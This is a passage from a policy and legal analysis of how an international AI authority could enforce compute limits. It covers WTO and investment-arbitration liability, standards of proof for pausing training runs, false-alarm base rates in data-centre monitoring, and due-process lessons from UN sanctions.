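Trade rules also have an exception for national security, and governments disagree about who decides when it applies. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in circumstances such as war or another emergency in international relations. If the exception is self-judging, the state that invokes it decides whether it applies.

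In *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, Ukraine complained that Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that its security was at stake and that the panel had no power to examine the matter. In April 2019 the panel rejected that argument but ruled for Russia. It held that the existence of an emergency is a fact that judges can check, and found that one had existed between the two countries since 2014. A state may largely decide what its security interests are and what is necessary to protect them, but it must do so in good faith, and the measure must be plausibly connected to the emergency.

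This division of work is sensible, but the United States rejects it. *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, an analysis by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes the view of successive American administrations that the exception is effectively self-judging. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium and a requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese, finding no emergency that would justify either measure. The United States said the WTO had no authority to second-guess its security decisions, and appealed both sets of rulings to an Appellate Body that had no members to hear them.

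The American argument has some force, because a panel of trade experts may be poorly placed to judge a military threat, and a government will not let it try if lives are at risk. But in the steel and aluminium disputes, the panels only had to decide whether a worldwide glut of metal was an emergency in international relations, and they could do that without secret intelligence.

State A might bring a WTO case if other members of the AI agreement stopped selling it chips, and they would invoke the security exception in Article XXI. Under the 2019 test, a single training run slightly above the limit would probably not be enough to justify the ban, although a confrontation over a secret programme might be. Article XXI also protects measures that states take to meet their UN Charter duties to maintain peace. An order from an AI authority would not qualify on its own, so the members might want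 a Security Council resolution to support it. Alternatively, they could agree in the AI treaty not to sue one another at the WTO for enforcing an order, provided the authority's own tribunal can review the order.

### How an investor sues a state

Companies cannot sue at the WTO, but many can bring claims under investment treaties. These treaties are usually between two countries. Each country promises to treat the other's investors in certain ways and agrees in advance to arbitration if an investor accuses it of breaking that promise. The investor does not need its own government's support, unlike the Belgian shareholders in *Barcelona Traction*.

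The investor typically notifies the state of the dispute and negotiates for some months before filing a request for arbitration, often with the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Each side normally appoints one arbitrator, and the president is chosen by both sides or by ICSID. An ICSID committee can annul the award for a few serious faults, such as a grave breach of procedure, but it cannot correct ordinary mistakes of fact or law.

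States that have joined ICSID must enforce its money awards as if their own courts had made them. An investor can therefore pursue the commercial assets abroad of a government that won't pay. In 2026 a federal judge in Washington entered judgment against Spain for more than €106 million over an energy award, according to Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute*.

Most of these treaties promise "fair and equitable treatment", which includes some due process. The phrase is vague, and tribunals disagree about how bad a procedure must be to violate it. The EU's trade agreement with Canada lists narrower grounds, including denial of justice, manifest arbitrariness and a fundamental breach of due process in court or administrative proceedings. A missed deadline would hardly be a violation, but banning a company on grounds that it never had a chance to answer might be.

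In *Metalclad v. Mexico*, an American company had built a hazardous-waste site after federal officials assured it that it had the necessary permits. The local council then refused a construction permit at a meeting that nobody had told the company about. In 2000 a tribunal awarded the company about $16.7 million. A Canadian court reviewed the award because the arbitration had its legal seat in Canada. The court rejected the tribunal's reasoning about transparency but left most of the award in place because the state's governor had later turned the site into a nature reserve, which counted as expropriation.

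### Expropriation and the state's defences

Expropriation means taking property for a public purpose, and treaties allow it if the state follows due process, does not discriminate and pays compensation. It can be indirect, where the investor keeps its title but a regulation destroys most of the property's value. Permanently banning a company from using its only data centre could qualify as indirect expropriation, but a 30-day pause almost certainly would not.

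The state's main defence is its police powers, its ordinary authority to protect health, safety and public order. Under this doctrine, a genuine regulation that does not discriminate is not expropriation, even if it is expensive for the investor. Philip Morris lost a claim against Uruguay on this basis in 2016, after the country required health warnings to cover 80 percent of cigarette packets. Tribunals often make due process a condition of the defence, so a state that denies the investor a hearing weakens its case on expropriation as well as on fair treatment.

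Some treaties also have security clauses. When India cancelled a contract for satellite capacity, Mauritian investors claimed that the government had expropriated their investment. A tribunal held in 2016 that the treaty's security clause covered the 60 percent of the radio spectrum that India had reserved for military use, but not the rest. A government that closed a data centre for security reasons and then used half of it for civilian research could expect a similar result.

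National constitutions can give companies comparable protection. In 2023 Denmark's Centre for Cybersecurity ordered TDC NET, a Danish network operator, to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from part of its fibre network. TDC NET had bought the equipment in good faith since 2011, and removing it meant replacing the whole network in question. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear* (Xu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Danish court ordered the state to pay the company 80 million kroner (about $12 million) of the 195 million it had claimed. The court emphasised that the order was directed at one company and went beyond ordinary regulation. A government can have to pay compensation for expropriation even if it had good security reasons for the order.

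### Huawei v. Sweden

Huawei's claim against Sweden is probably the closest investment case to an order barring an AI model. On 20 October 2020 the Swedish telecoms regulator published the conditions for a 5G frequency auction. The conditions barred network operators from installing Huawei products in the central functions of their 5G networks and required them to remove existing ones used for the same purpose by 1 January 2025. The licences run until the end of 2045.

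Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (2022) alleges that Sweden denied the company fair and equitable treatment, discriminated against it and indirectly expropriated its investment. Huawei says it received no list of accusations and no opportunity to respond. In May 2020 the Swedish regulator had said publicly that it saw no reason to exclude any supplier. On 30 September the security police and the armed forces recommended excluding Huawei. The operators received the two agencies' reports on 5 October and had until 9 October to comment, but Huawei says it did not receive them before the decision.

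This is the claimant's version, and Sweden has answers to it. Western security services had long worried that Chinese law could oblige companies to help the country's intelligence agencies. Testing existing equipment cannot rule that out, just as Anthropic's proof that it could not tamper with an installed model did not settle what future models might do. The decision was also formally addressed to the operators, but that is a weak reason for not hearing Huawei, since the regulator named the company and its loss was the purpose of the condition.

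Huawei got a later hearing when its Swedish subsidiary challenged the ban in the country's administrative courts. The appeal court in Stockholm upheld the ban, according to TelecomLead's *Court in Sweden upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G network*. The arbitrators may decide that those proceedings made up for the missing notice, or that the hearing came too late to matter because the operators had already signed contracts with Huawei's competitors.

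The arbitrators in Huawei's case against Sweden do not appear to have announced a decision yet. Huawei filed its claim in January 2022, and the arbitrators heard the case in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set a June 2025 deadline for the last submissions on costs. UNCTAD's *Sweden*, a list kept by the UN's trade and development body that is not always up to date, gives the case as pending and Huawei's claim as 5.2 billion kronor, or about $569 million. The deadline for removing Huawei's equipment passed long ago, so money is the only remedy that could still make much difference.

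### Whether damages deter regulation

Critics of investment arbitration argue that the prospect of investors' claims stops governments from regulating, an effect they call regulatory chill. New Zealand, for example, announced in 2013 that it would wait for the outcome of legal challenges to Australia's plain cigarette packaging before bringing in its own, and did not pass the law until 2016. According to UNCTAD, Germany paid the Swedish energy company Vattenfall about €1.4 billion in a settlement after deciding to close nuclear power plants early. A poor country facing a claim of that size might give up its policy.

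Defenders of investment arbitration reply that states often win. *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors' 353M Euro Claim Against Germany* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that arbitrators unanimously rejected a €353 million claim over Germany's new rules for wind power, in an award made public in July 2026. Philip Morris lost against Australia as well as Uruguay. The nuclear settlement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Germany's own constitutional court had already held that the government owed the energy companies some compensation.

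Another reply is that the threat of damages improves decisions, because a government that must pay for a careless order will check the facts first. This is persuasive if the state pays only for serious unfairness that it could easily have avoided, but less so if the rules are too vague for a careful government to tell whether it will lose, or if it must act before the evidence is complete. A missed AI violation might harm people in every country, while the damages for a wrongful sanction would come from one country's budget. That gives State A a reason to be too cautious about imposing sanctions, even if its officials are perfectly rational.

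### State A's bill for obeying the authority

Romania has had to pay investors for a policy change it made while meeting an international demand. It had offered tax and customs incentives to companies that invested in poorer regions, then withdrew most of them early as it prepared to join the EU. Two Swedish investors, Ioan and Viorel Micula, had built food factories in those regions. UNCTAD records that arbitrators awarded the investors 376.4 million lei, about $116 million, for unfair treatment. The European Commission then decided that paying the award was itself an illegal subsidy and told Romania to recover the money, so Romania could not comply with both the award and the Commission's decision.

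State A could be in a similar position after the mistaken pause. The firm is a local company, so it generally could not bring an investment treaty claim against its own government. Its investors in State B could, if the two countries had a suitable treaty. They might claim their share of the firm's $60 million loss, which would be about $36 million if they owned 60 percent of the firm.

State A would answer that the authority had ordered the pause. This would not be enough on its own, just as it was not for Switzerland in the Al-Dulimi case, because a promise to the AI authority does not cancel an earlier promise to State B. If State B had also joined the AI agreement, State A could argue more strongly that both governments had accepted such orders. It could add that a short pause based on credible monitoring was a reasonable use of its police powers. The monitors' mistake would not by itself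 make the treatment unfair, since fair and equitable treatment does not require officials to be right every time.

The investors' case would be much stronger if State A had carried out the order without looking at the firm's logs. But State A might not have had a choice. If the authority sent only an instruction and kept its evidence secret, State A could not tell the firm what allegations it had to answer. State A would then be liable for the authority's poor procedure, and governments that expected this would take longer to obey.

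An AI agreement should therefore prevent investors from suing a state for a measure that the authority required, but only if they or the firm can claim from the authority instead. The members could pay into a compensation fund in proportion to the computing power on their territory. If the authority's tribunal found a pause wrongful, the fund would pay the firm's idle costs within weeks. It should not pay for lost profits from a run that the agreement prohibited. Otherwise, a company could break the limit and still collect money because the authority's letter to it was flawed. State A should still pay for its own faults, such as ignoring an order to lift the pause.

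## How sure the authority must be

A compensation fund pays for wrongful pauses after they happen, but how many occur depends largely on how much evidence the authority needs before it acts. An order can be reasonable when the authority issues it and still turn out to be a mistake.

The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be of the facts. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the firm in State A carried out one oversized run. That meets the "more likely than not" standard of American civil courts, but not "clear and convincing" evidence, which some lawyers loosely equate with 75 percent. The burden of proof determines who loses if the panel cannot tell whether there was one run or two.

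The standard of review is how closely a court re-examines the panel's conclusion. A court that asks only whether the conclusion was reasonable might uphold it even if the judges themselves would have put the chance that the accusation was true at 45 percent. Lenient review can therefore undo a strict standard of proof, so judges have good reason to check the factual basis themselves, as they did for Kadi.

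### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the target is violating the agreement, H the harm if the authority misses a violation, and C the cost of sanctioning a compliant target. If the authority acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C, because it does damage only if the target is compliant. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × H. It should act when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (H + C) > C, so the authority should act when

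p > C / (C + H)

If a mistaken 30-day pause would cost the firm $60 million and a missed violation would do an average of $60 million of harm, a pause is justified when the probability of a violation is above 50 percent. If the average harm were $540 million, the threshold would fall to 10 percent. These averages include the many violations that would harm nobody. Both thresholds assume that the pause would prevent all of the harm and that stopping a real violator has a negligible cost.

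The law professor John Kaplan applied this kind of reasoning to trials in 1968. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Kaplan's *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* include the objection that a judge's job is to find the truth, whatever the consequences. An AI agreement could largely meet this objection by setting the threshold for each kind of order in advance. The panel would then estimate the probability without considering the consequences.

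Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, defends a similar rule for decisions about future conduct, such as licences and injunctions. In his example, a driving examiner should be much surer that an applicant is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous substances than before giving them an ordinary licence. He also subtracts the harmful activity's value to the person doing it, so H should be the harm from an illegal training run minus whatever good the run would have done.

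Punishment for past conduct needs a different calculation because it mainly affects what people do beforehand. Kaplow weighs the violations that a penalty deters against the harmless activity that fear of a mistaken penalty discourages. If the authority fined firms on weak evidence, a cautious developer might stay far below the computation limit and give up research that the agreement allows. Pausing a run and fining the developer for it can therefore require different standards of proof.

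### How many alarms are true

The probability p depends on how common violations are and how good the monitoring is. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 data centres are violating the agreement, and that monitoring flags 95 percent of violators and 2 percent of compliant centres. Suppose also that a hearing then clears 80 percent of the compliant centres flagged and, by mistake, 5 percent of the violators flagged.

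| | Violating | Compliant | Share violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Flagged by monitoring | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 | 990 × 0.02 = 19.8 | 9.5 / 29.3 = 32% |
| Still under suspicion after the hearing | 9.5 × 0.95 = 9.0 | 19.8 × 0.20 = 4.0 | 9.0 / 13.0 = 70% |

About two thirds of the alarms are false, even though the monitoring seems accurate, because there are 99 compliant data centres for every violator. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), how often a screening test goes wrong depends on the base rate (here, 1 in 100), the test's accuracy and the cutoff for a positive result. If 100 of the 1,000 data centres were violating, the same monitoring would produce 95 true alarms and 18 false ones, so 84 percent of alarms would be true.

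The hearing prevents about 16 wrongful sanctions and clears, on average, about 0.5 violators, so about 3 percent of the data centres it clears are violating. Whether this is worthwhile depends on H, the harm done by a missed violation. If a 30-day pause costs $60 million, the threshold rule supports releasing the cleared data centres when H is below about $2 billion. If H is higher, the authority should keep checking them, for instance by sending inspectors.

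A result of 70 percent would meet a "more likely than not" standard, so the authority would sanction all 13 remaining data centres, including four compliant ones. If the standard were 75 percent, the authority would need further evidence before it could sanction any of them.

Using base rates against an individual target is controversial. Kaplow thinks ignoring them when regulating future conduct would be harmful, since no doctor would interpret a test without them. Base rates also help a compliant firm when violations are rare. But if many firms in State A cheat, an honest firm there becomes more suspect because of what the others did. The authority could reasonably use base rates to decide where to send inspectors or whether to order a short pause, but require evidence about the particular firm before a final finding.

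### What real monitoring might achieve

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a detector that uses only an electricity meter. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In simulations where no one tried to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96 percent of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

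Those rates apply to five-minute observations. A day contains 288 of them, so a compliant data centre would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the observations over a full day and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. The detector still caught 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguise they found. In the example of 1,000 data centres, about nine alarms would be true and one false, so about 90 percent would be true even before a hearing.

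This is encouraging, but the detector only detects a rhythm, which does not prove that the computers are training a model. Processing a large batch of customer requests can produce a similar pattern, as can the chips' own power management. The detector also cannot measure the size of a run or identify which of several runs it has detected, so it would not settle whether the firm in State A carried out one run or two. Detection may also be harder in real data centres than in the simulated ones.

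Nuclear inspectors have long had to allow for such mistakes. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, when the IAEA defined its goals for detecting diverted material, its technical advisers listed the probability of a false alarm among four quantities the agency needed to set. A Nuclear Policy 101 lecture (2025) cites an IAEA glossary for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. At that rate, only 16 percent of the alarms in the example would be true. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, an anomaly in a seal or camera does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material. Inspectors find out by measuring the material, and an AI authority could likewise treat an alarm as grounds for demanding logs.

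### Whether to pause during the hearing

Suppose the hearing takes 10 days, a pause costs $2 million a day, and a violating run has a 5 percent chance of causing harm during those 10 days. The alarm is the authority's only evidence, so the probability of a violation is 32.4 percent.

If the authority pauses first, it wastes $20 million whenever the firm is compliant. The chance of that is 67.6 percent, so the expected cost is 0.676 × $20 million = $13.52 million. If it hears the firm first, harm H occurs only if the firm is violating and the harm arrives within the 10 days. The chance of both is 0.324 × 0.05 = 0.0162. Pausing first is better when

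0.0162 × H > $13.52 million

which means that H must exceed roughly $835 million.

H here is the damage if something goes wrong, whereas H in the threshold rule was an average over all violations. The calculation assumes that the pause would prevent the harm completely and that the hearing would reach the same result either way. It also leaves out the violator's own losses and the commercial lead a compliant firm might lose to competitors.

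The 5 percent is the least certain number in the calculation. If the true chance is 0.5 percent, the authority should pause first only if the harm would exceed $8.35 billion. Better evidence lowers this threshold. If a second source had already raised the probability of a violation to 70 percent, the threshold would fall to about $171 million.

If the risk is spread evenly over time, shortening the hearing to two days does not change the $835 million figure, because it cuts both the cost and the danger to a fifth. But it greatly reduces the harm from either mistake, so an authority that cannot estimate the danger would gain more from a faster hearing than from a better formula.

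### When the harm could be extinction

The threshold rule has a troubling result if H is the end of humanity. Even if the loss is only $100 trillion, less than a year of the world's economic output, the threshold for a $60 million pause is about one in 1.7 million. In the example, one in every hundred data centres is violating, which is far above that threshold, so under the rule the authority should pause all 1,000 without waiting for an alarm.

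Most violations would not cause extinction, which is part of the answer. If a run above the limit has a one in a million chance of causing the $100 trillion loss, the expected harm is $100 million and the threshold is 37.5 percent. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected harm is $10 billion and the threshold is 0.6 percent, which again justifies pausing everyone. Nobody can measure this probability well enough to choose between these two estimates, and the people who most want an AI authority would put it much higher.

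A very low threshold also invites abuse. If a 1 percent suspicion were enough, a government could stop a competitor's run with an anonymous tip. Kaplow accepts that a high standard of proof can be especially valuable when officials might use the law against their opponents. But he points out that nobody knows in advance which cases are abusive, and a high standard for every case would let more real violators go free. The authority could instead keep a low standard for short pauses and require some evidence that did not come from the accuser or its allies.

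Repeated wrongful sanctions could also destroy the agreement. Suppose each one has a 1 percent chance of making a state leave, and that a state's departure leads on average to 10 unstopped violations, each doing harm H. A wrongful sanction then does an expected harm of 0.01 × 10 × H, or 0.1H, on top of the firm's losses. As H grows, the firm's losses become negligible and the threshold approaches 0.1H / (0.1H + H), which is about 9 percent.

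However terrible the harm, the threshold no longer falls to zero, because wrongful sanctions now increase the risk of the same catastrophe. An alarm that is 32 percent likely to be true would still justify a pause, but a 1 percent suspicion would not. The 9 percent threshold depends on invented numbers, and states might also leave if they saw violators go unpunished, which would lower the threshold again. But anyone who uses the risk of extinction to justify acting on almost no evidence has to explain why wrongful sanctions would not increase that risk too.

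The best argument for acting on weak evidence is that the authority can lift a pause. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. A short pause is such an option, since it gives the authority time to read the logs before it decides anything lasting. If the expected harm from a missed violation is $100 million, the thresholds are:

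| Measure | Cost if the target is compliant | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Three-day pause | $6 million | 6% |
| 30-day pause | $60 million | 37.5% |
| Destroying chips | $1 billion | 91% |

The table somewhat overstates the value of the short pause, which prevents the harm only if the authority learns enough in three days to decide what to do next. The authority could also impose a 30-day pause on 6 percent suspicion by renewing a three-day pause nine times. Each renewal should therefore have to meet the standard for the total length of the pause.

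### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle comes mainly from environmental law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the principle extends to AI and obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction. If regulators wait for proof of that risk, they may act too late.

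Critics reply that regulation would sacrifice benefits that are certain in order to avoid a danger that may not exist. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues more fundamentally that the strongest versions of the principle are "literally paralyzing", because every choice creates risks, including doing nothing. Pausing a medical model, for example, might lead to deaths. Sunstein still supports precautions against worst cases in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), partly because politicians tend to delay when the burdens are immediate and the benefits come much later.

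Precaution is a good reason for states to set a low computation limit while scientists disagree about the danger, but a weaker reason to accept poor evidence that a particular firm exceeded the limit. Scientists may be unable to say how dangerous a training run of 10²⁴ operations is, but whether the firm carried one out is a question of fact that the authority can usually settle from the firm's logs. If the states have already built a safety margin into the limit, a run slightly above it is also less likely to be catastrophic, so H is smaller. The authority would then be counting the same danger twice if it assumed the full danger when judging the evidence.

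### Making the target prove its innocence

Some supporters of the precautionary principle would reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer must show it has done nothing dangerous. Druzin and colleagues concede that this reading of the principle lacks sufficient international support. In the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not by itself reverse the burden of proof.

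The main argument for reversing the burden of proof is that the party creating a danger may hold most of the evidence about it, as Judge Christopher Weeramantry reasoned in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests. The firm in State A has the logs, and under the ordinary rule it might benefit from losing them. Reversal would give it a strong incentive to keep good records, and would stop a violator from winning merely because it had hidden the evidence well.

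In the base-rate example, two thirds of the flagged data centres are compliant, so a rule that presumed them guilty would usually be wrong. It would do the most harm to small firms that keep poor records, and it would let a competitor force a firm to open its files just by raising a suspicion.

States would have an even harder time, because they might have to prove they have no secret data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 powerful chips, but may miss smaller ones. If investigators cannot rule out hidden sites, an honest government cannot prove it has none. States accused of hiding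 nuclear material already face this difficulty under the IAEA's "not able to verify" rule.

Reversing the burden of proof is easier to defend before a training run begins, because the developer knows what it plans to do and can run the tests that the authority asks for. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that the drug is safe, and Druzin and colleagues similarly want developers to understand a model's dangers before they release it. When a developer is accused over a past run, the evidence may no longer exist. The MIRI drafts go further than reversing the burden, because a firm that trained above the limit without permission is presumed to have been aiming at superintelligence, even if it can prove otherwise.

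The authority can get most of the benefit of reversing the burden of proof by requiring the developer to produce evidence while keeping the duty to persuade the panel. A developer would have to keep its logs for a fixed period, say three years, and hand them over when the authority showed reasonable grounds for suspicion. If the developer refused or had deleted the logs early, the panel could infer that they would have supported the accusation. If the developer produced complete logs and the panel still could not tell whether there had been one run or two, the authority would lose.

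## Whether strong due process helps or hinders enforcement

If the authority loses whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, some violators will escape sanctions. Critics of strong due process think this is unacceptable when the harm could be catastrophic. Its defenders reply that an authority without due process would soon have few governments willing to carry out its orders.

Critics of strong due process rely on four premises. AI advances faster than a panel can hear a case. A firm that receives notice can hide the evidence or finish its training run. Disclosure exposes the satellites and informants behind an accusation. And a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can litigate until the order no longer matters. If these premises are true, each extra right makes the authority more likely to miss a violation.

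Defenders of strong due process expect hearings to remove mistaken orders, which gives national courts less reason to block the remaining ones. They think states will join and stay if they can contest findings, and will check their intelligence more carefully if others will test it. They also hope that a state that trusts the authority's rulings will be more reluctant to bomb a rival's data centre on suspicion.

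Both sides could be right, because most of the harm critics fear would happen within days of an accusation, while the benefits defenders expect would build up over years.

### The pace of AI

The critics can cite METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that they would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier one.

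If AI progress doubles in speed, as much progress happens during a six-month appeal as used to happen in a year. If the training run continues during the appeal, the danger grows, but if the authority has already paused it, the delay mostly hurts the firm, whose competitors keep improving. Faster progress is therefore a reason for the authority to act quickly and then hear the firm quickly, but not to refuse it a hearing.

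Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A wrongful pause of that length could erase a top American developer's lead. The American government would be unlikely to join an authority that could impose such a pause without hearing the developer.

METR's figure also covers only one company. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny. METR was also measuring progress on benchmarks, while the length of a hearing depends on how long engineers need to read a firm's logs.

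### Hiding, secrecy and delay

Nuclear inspections offer some evidence of what suspects do when warned. In 2003 Iran refused for months to let IAEA inspectors take samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, and renovated the building in the meantime. The samples inspectors finally took that August still contained enriched uranium. Computer logs are easier to erase than uranium dust, so the critics' worry about warning suspects is probably more justified for AI. But it supports secrecy only until the authority has copied the logs and sealed the chips, because the firm then has much less left to destroy.

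METR's work at Anthropic is a useful test of the worry about disclosure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still use it to reach its conclusions, and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. An outsider can therefore examine secrets without publishing them, although readers then have to trust the outsider.

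Governments may be less willing to share their files than a company that agreed to an assessment, but their reluctance can fade. *Due Process and Targeted Sanctions* (Eckert, Biersteker and colleagues, 2012) counted 11 states with formal arrangements to share confidential material with the UN Ombudsperson. The office has since doubled the number of arrangements.

Litigation can be slow, as Intel's dispute with the European Commission shows, but a company gains little by dragging out a weak case if the order stays in force during the appeal. The delays that critics cite are therefore a poor argument against allowing appeals.

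Critics of strong due process could add that it takes up scarce staff time. The UN committee that oversees terrorism sanctions spent two years, until July 2010, reviewing all 488 names then on its list. Eckert and colleagues support strong procedures, but they report that this review distracted the committee from preventing terrorism. An AI authority would have this problem if the same engineers answered appeals and inspected data centres.

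### What the UN listings show

The best evidence for defenders of strong due process comes from the terrorism list, because the Security Council created an independent reviewer, the Ombudsperson, for that list but not for the others. According to Biersteker and van den Herik, 19 court challenges to UN listings ended before the Ombudsperson started work in 2010, and 18 of them concerned the terrorism list. Another 31 ended between then and 2023, but only 14 concerned that list. The number of concluded challenges to the other lists rose from one to 17.

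That is what one would expect if people stop suing when they have a credible alternative. But the committee was also removing names through its own reviews, and many claimants dropped their lawsuits once they were off the list. The other lists were also becoming more important, which would have led to more lawsuits anyway.

Poor procedure left EU sanctions vulnerable to legal challenge, but it did not make them collapse. By the end of 2012, claimants had won 15 of 22 challenges to sanctions that the EU had imposed on its own initiative. Eckert and colleagues blame these losses mainly on vague reasons and a lack of evidence. In the late 2000s, some people also feared that European states would stop carrying out Security Council sanctions if their courts told them to. That did not happen in Kadi's case, where his money stayed frozen through two court defeats for the EU.

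Independent review does not appear to have discouraged governments from using sanctions. The list shrank at first, from 371 names in 2009 to 295 in December 2012, and the Ombudsperson's cases accounted for 43 removals. But by 2025 it had grown to 343, even though the committee had granted about 50 more petitions in that time. Governments must therefore have added roughly 100 names or more after the reforms.

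The UN added names to its terrorism sanctions list much faster in the years after 2001 than it did later, but this may have little to do with due process. The Soufan Center's *Assessing the Utility of the UN's Terrorism Sanctions Regime* (2024) describes the sanctions as most active in the years after the September 11 attacks, when governments were responding to an emergency.

Governments were also slow to list people when the procedure was weak. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Patterns of Implementation* reports that the UN took almost three years to name anyone under its sanctions on recruiters of child soldiers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A year after it created sanctions for Somalia, it had named nobody. The lack of due process troubled some European governments, but for others the controversy may have been "an excuse for inaction".

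Cockayne, Brubaker and Jayakody (2018), in *Fairly clear risks*, concluded that fair procedure had become an important influence on whether states carried out terrorism sanctions. According to their publisher, UN University, they studied court cases and interviewed more than 20 insiders. Interviews can show why officials hesitated, but not how often governments would have acted differently under a fairer system. Cockayne and colleagues also found that similar concerns had seldom arisen over sanctions on weapons proliferation, which are the closer parallel to AI.

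Sanctions often fail even when they are well run. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international research project, found that about a third of UN sanctions over 20 years had influenced their targets, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Watson panel evaluates U.N. sanctions* (2013). That figure does not isolate the effect of due process, so it is not evidence that fairer sanctions work better.

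It is also hard to tell how often the Ombudsperson's hearings corrected mistakes. In 2012 the Ombudsperson recommended removing Saad al-Faqih, a Saudi dissident living in Britain. Saudi Arabia objected, and 11 of the committee's 15 members sided with it, but he came off the list because the other four did not. Because the Ombudsperson's report is secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the process protected a dissident from his own government or whether the 11 governments had good intelligence and lost on a voting rule.

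Governments can also get around a fair procedure. In February 2012, on the day the terrorism committee decided to take the businessman Ahmed Ali Nur Jim'ale off its list, the UN put him on its Somalia list, which the Ombudsperson cannot review. An AI agreement should therefore give targets a right to seek review of any sanction that causes them a loss, whichever list or committee it comes from.

### Whether fair treatment produces obedience

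Many defenders of due process also appeal to research on procedural justice, the theory that people are more likely to obey authorities that treat them fairly. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who considered the police and courts legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, and their views of legitimacy depended heavily on whether they thought the authorities were fair.

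Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep accepted in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) that people who see the police as fair are more likely to obey the law, but doubted that fair treatment caused the obedience. People who already respect the law may both obey it and describe the police as fair. Nagin and Telep found no good evidence that a policy of treating people more fairly had made them more law-abiding.

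In 2022 David Weisburd and colleagues published an experiment that answers part of this criticism. They randomly assigned 120 crime hot spots in three American cities either to officers trained in procedural justice or to ordinary policing. Crime fell 14 percent in the first group relative to the second. But residents there did not rate the police as significantly more legitimate, so the training may have worked for a reason other than the one Tyler proposed.

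These findings are weak evidence of how the United States or China would respond to a ruling. A driver who feels respected by a police officer may slow down next time, but a government deciding whether to abandon a powerful model will consider what its rivals are doing. Fairness could still influence a government indirectly, because officials who want to comply with a ruling against their own country can defend it more easily at home if the authority heard their side. Surveys of Chicago residents don't measure how strong that effect would be.

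### Management or punishment

Treaty scholars have had a similar debate about states. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally try to keep their agreements, and that breaches usually come from unclear rules, limited capacity or the time it takes to change policy. They thought reporting, technical help and negotiation worked better than sanctions. On this view, a hearing is a form of enforcement because it shows whether State A misread the limit or has too few inspectors.

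George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high mainly because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. The more a treaty requires, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the heavier the punishment needed to prevent it.

An agreement that stopped the leading powers from training better models would demand a lot of them, so Downs and colleagues probably better predict how those powers would behave. The account by Chayes and Chayes fits the many countries that have no advanced AI industry and would struggle to staff an inspectorate. Ordinary treaties are a poor guide to either group if a single violation could be catastrophic, because the authority might not get a chance to punish it and deter the next one.

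Punishment also deters only if it mostly hits violators. Suppose that cheating is worth g to a firm and the penalty is F. The authority penalises a violator with probability d and a compliant firm with probability w. A violator can expect g − dF and a compliant firm −wF, so obeying pays when

(d − w) × F > g

In the earlier example of 1,000 data centres, monitoring alone gives a gap (d − w) of 95 − 2 = 93 percentage points. The hearing clears a few of the violators flagged and most of the compliant firms flagged, which lowers d to 90.25 percent and w to 0.4 percent. The gap shrinks to 89.85 points, so with monitoring this accurate, hearings slightly weaken deterrence, as the critics claim. If monitoring flagged 20 percent of compliant firms instead of 2 percent, the same hearing would widen the gap from 75 to about 86 points.

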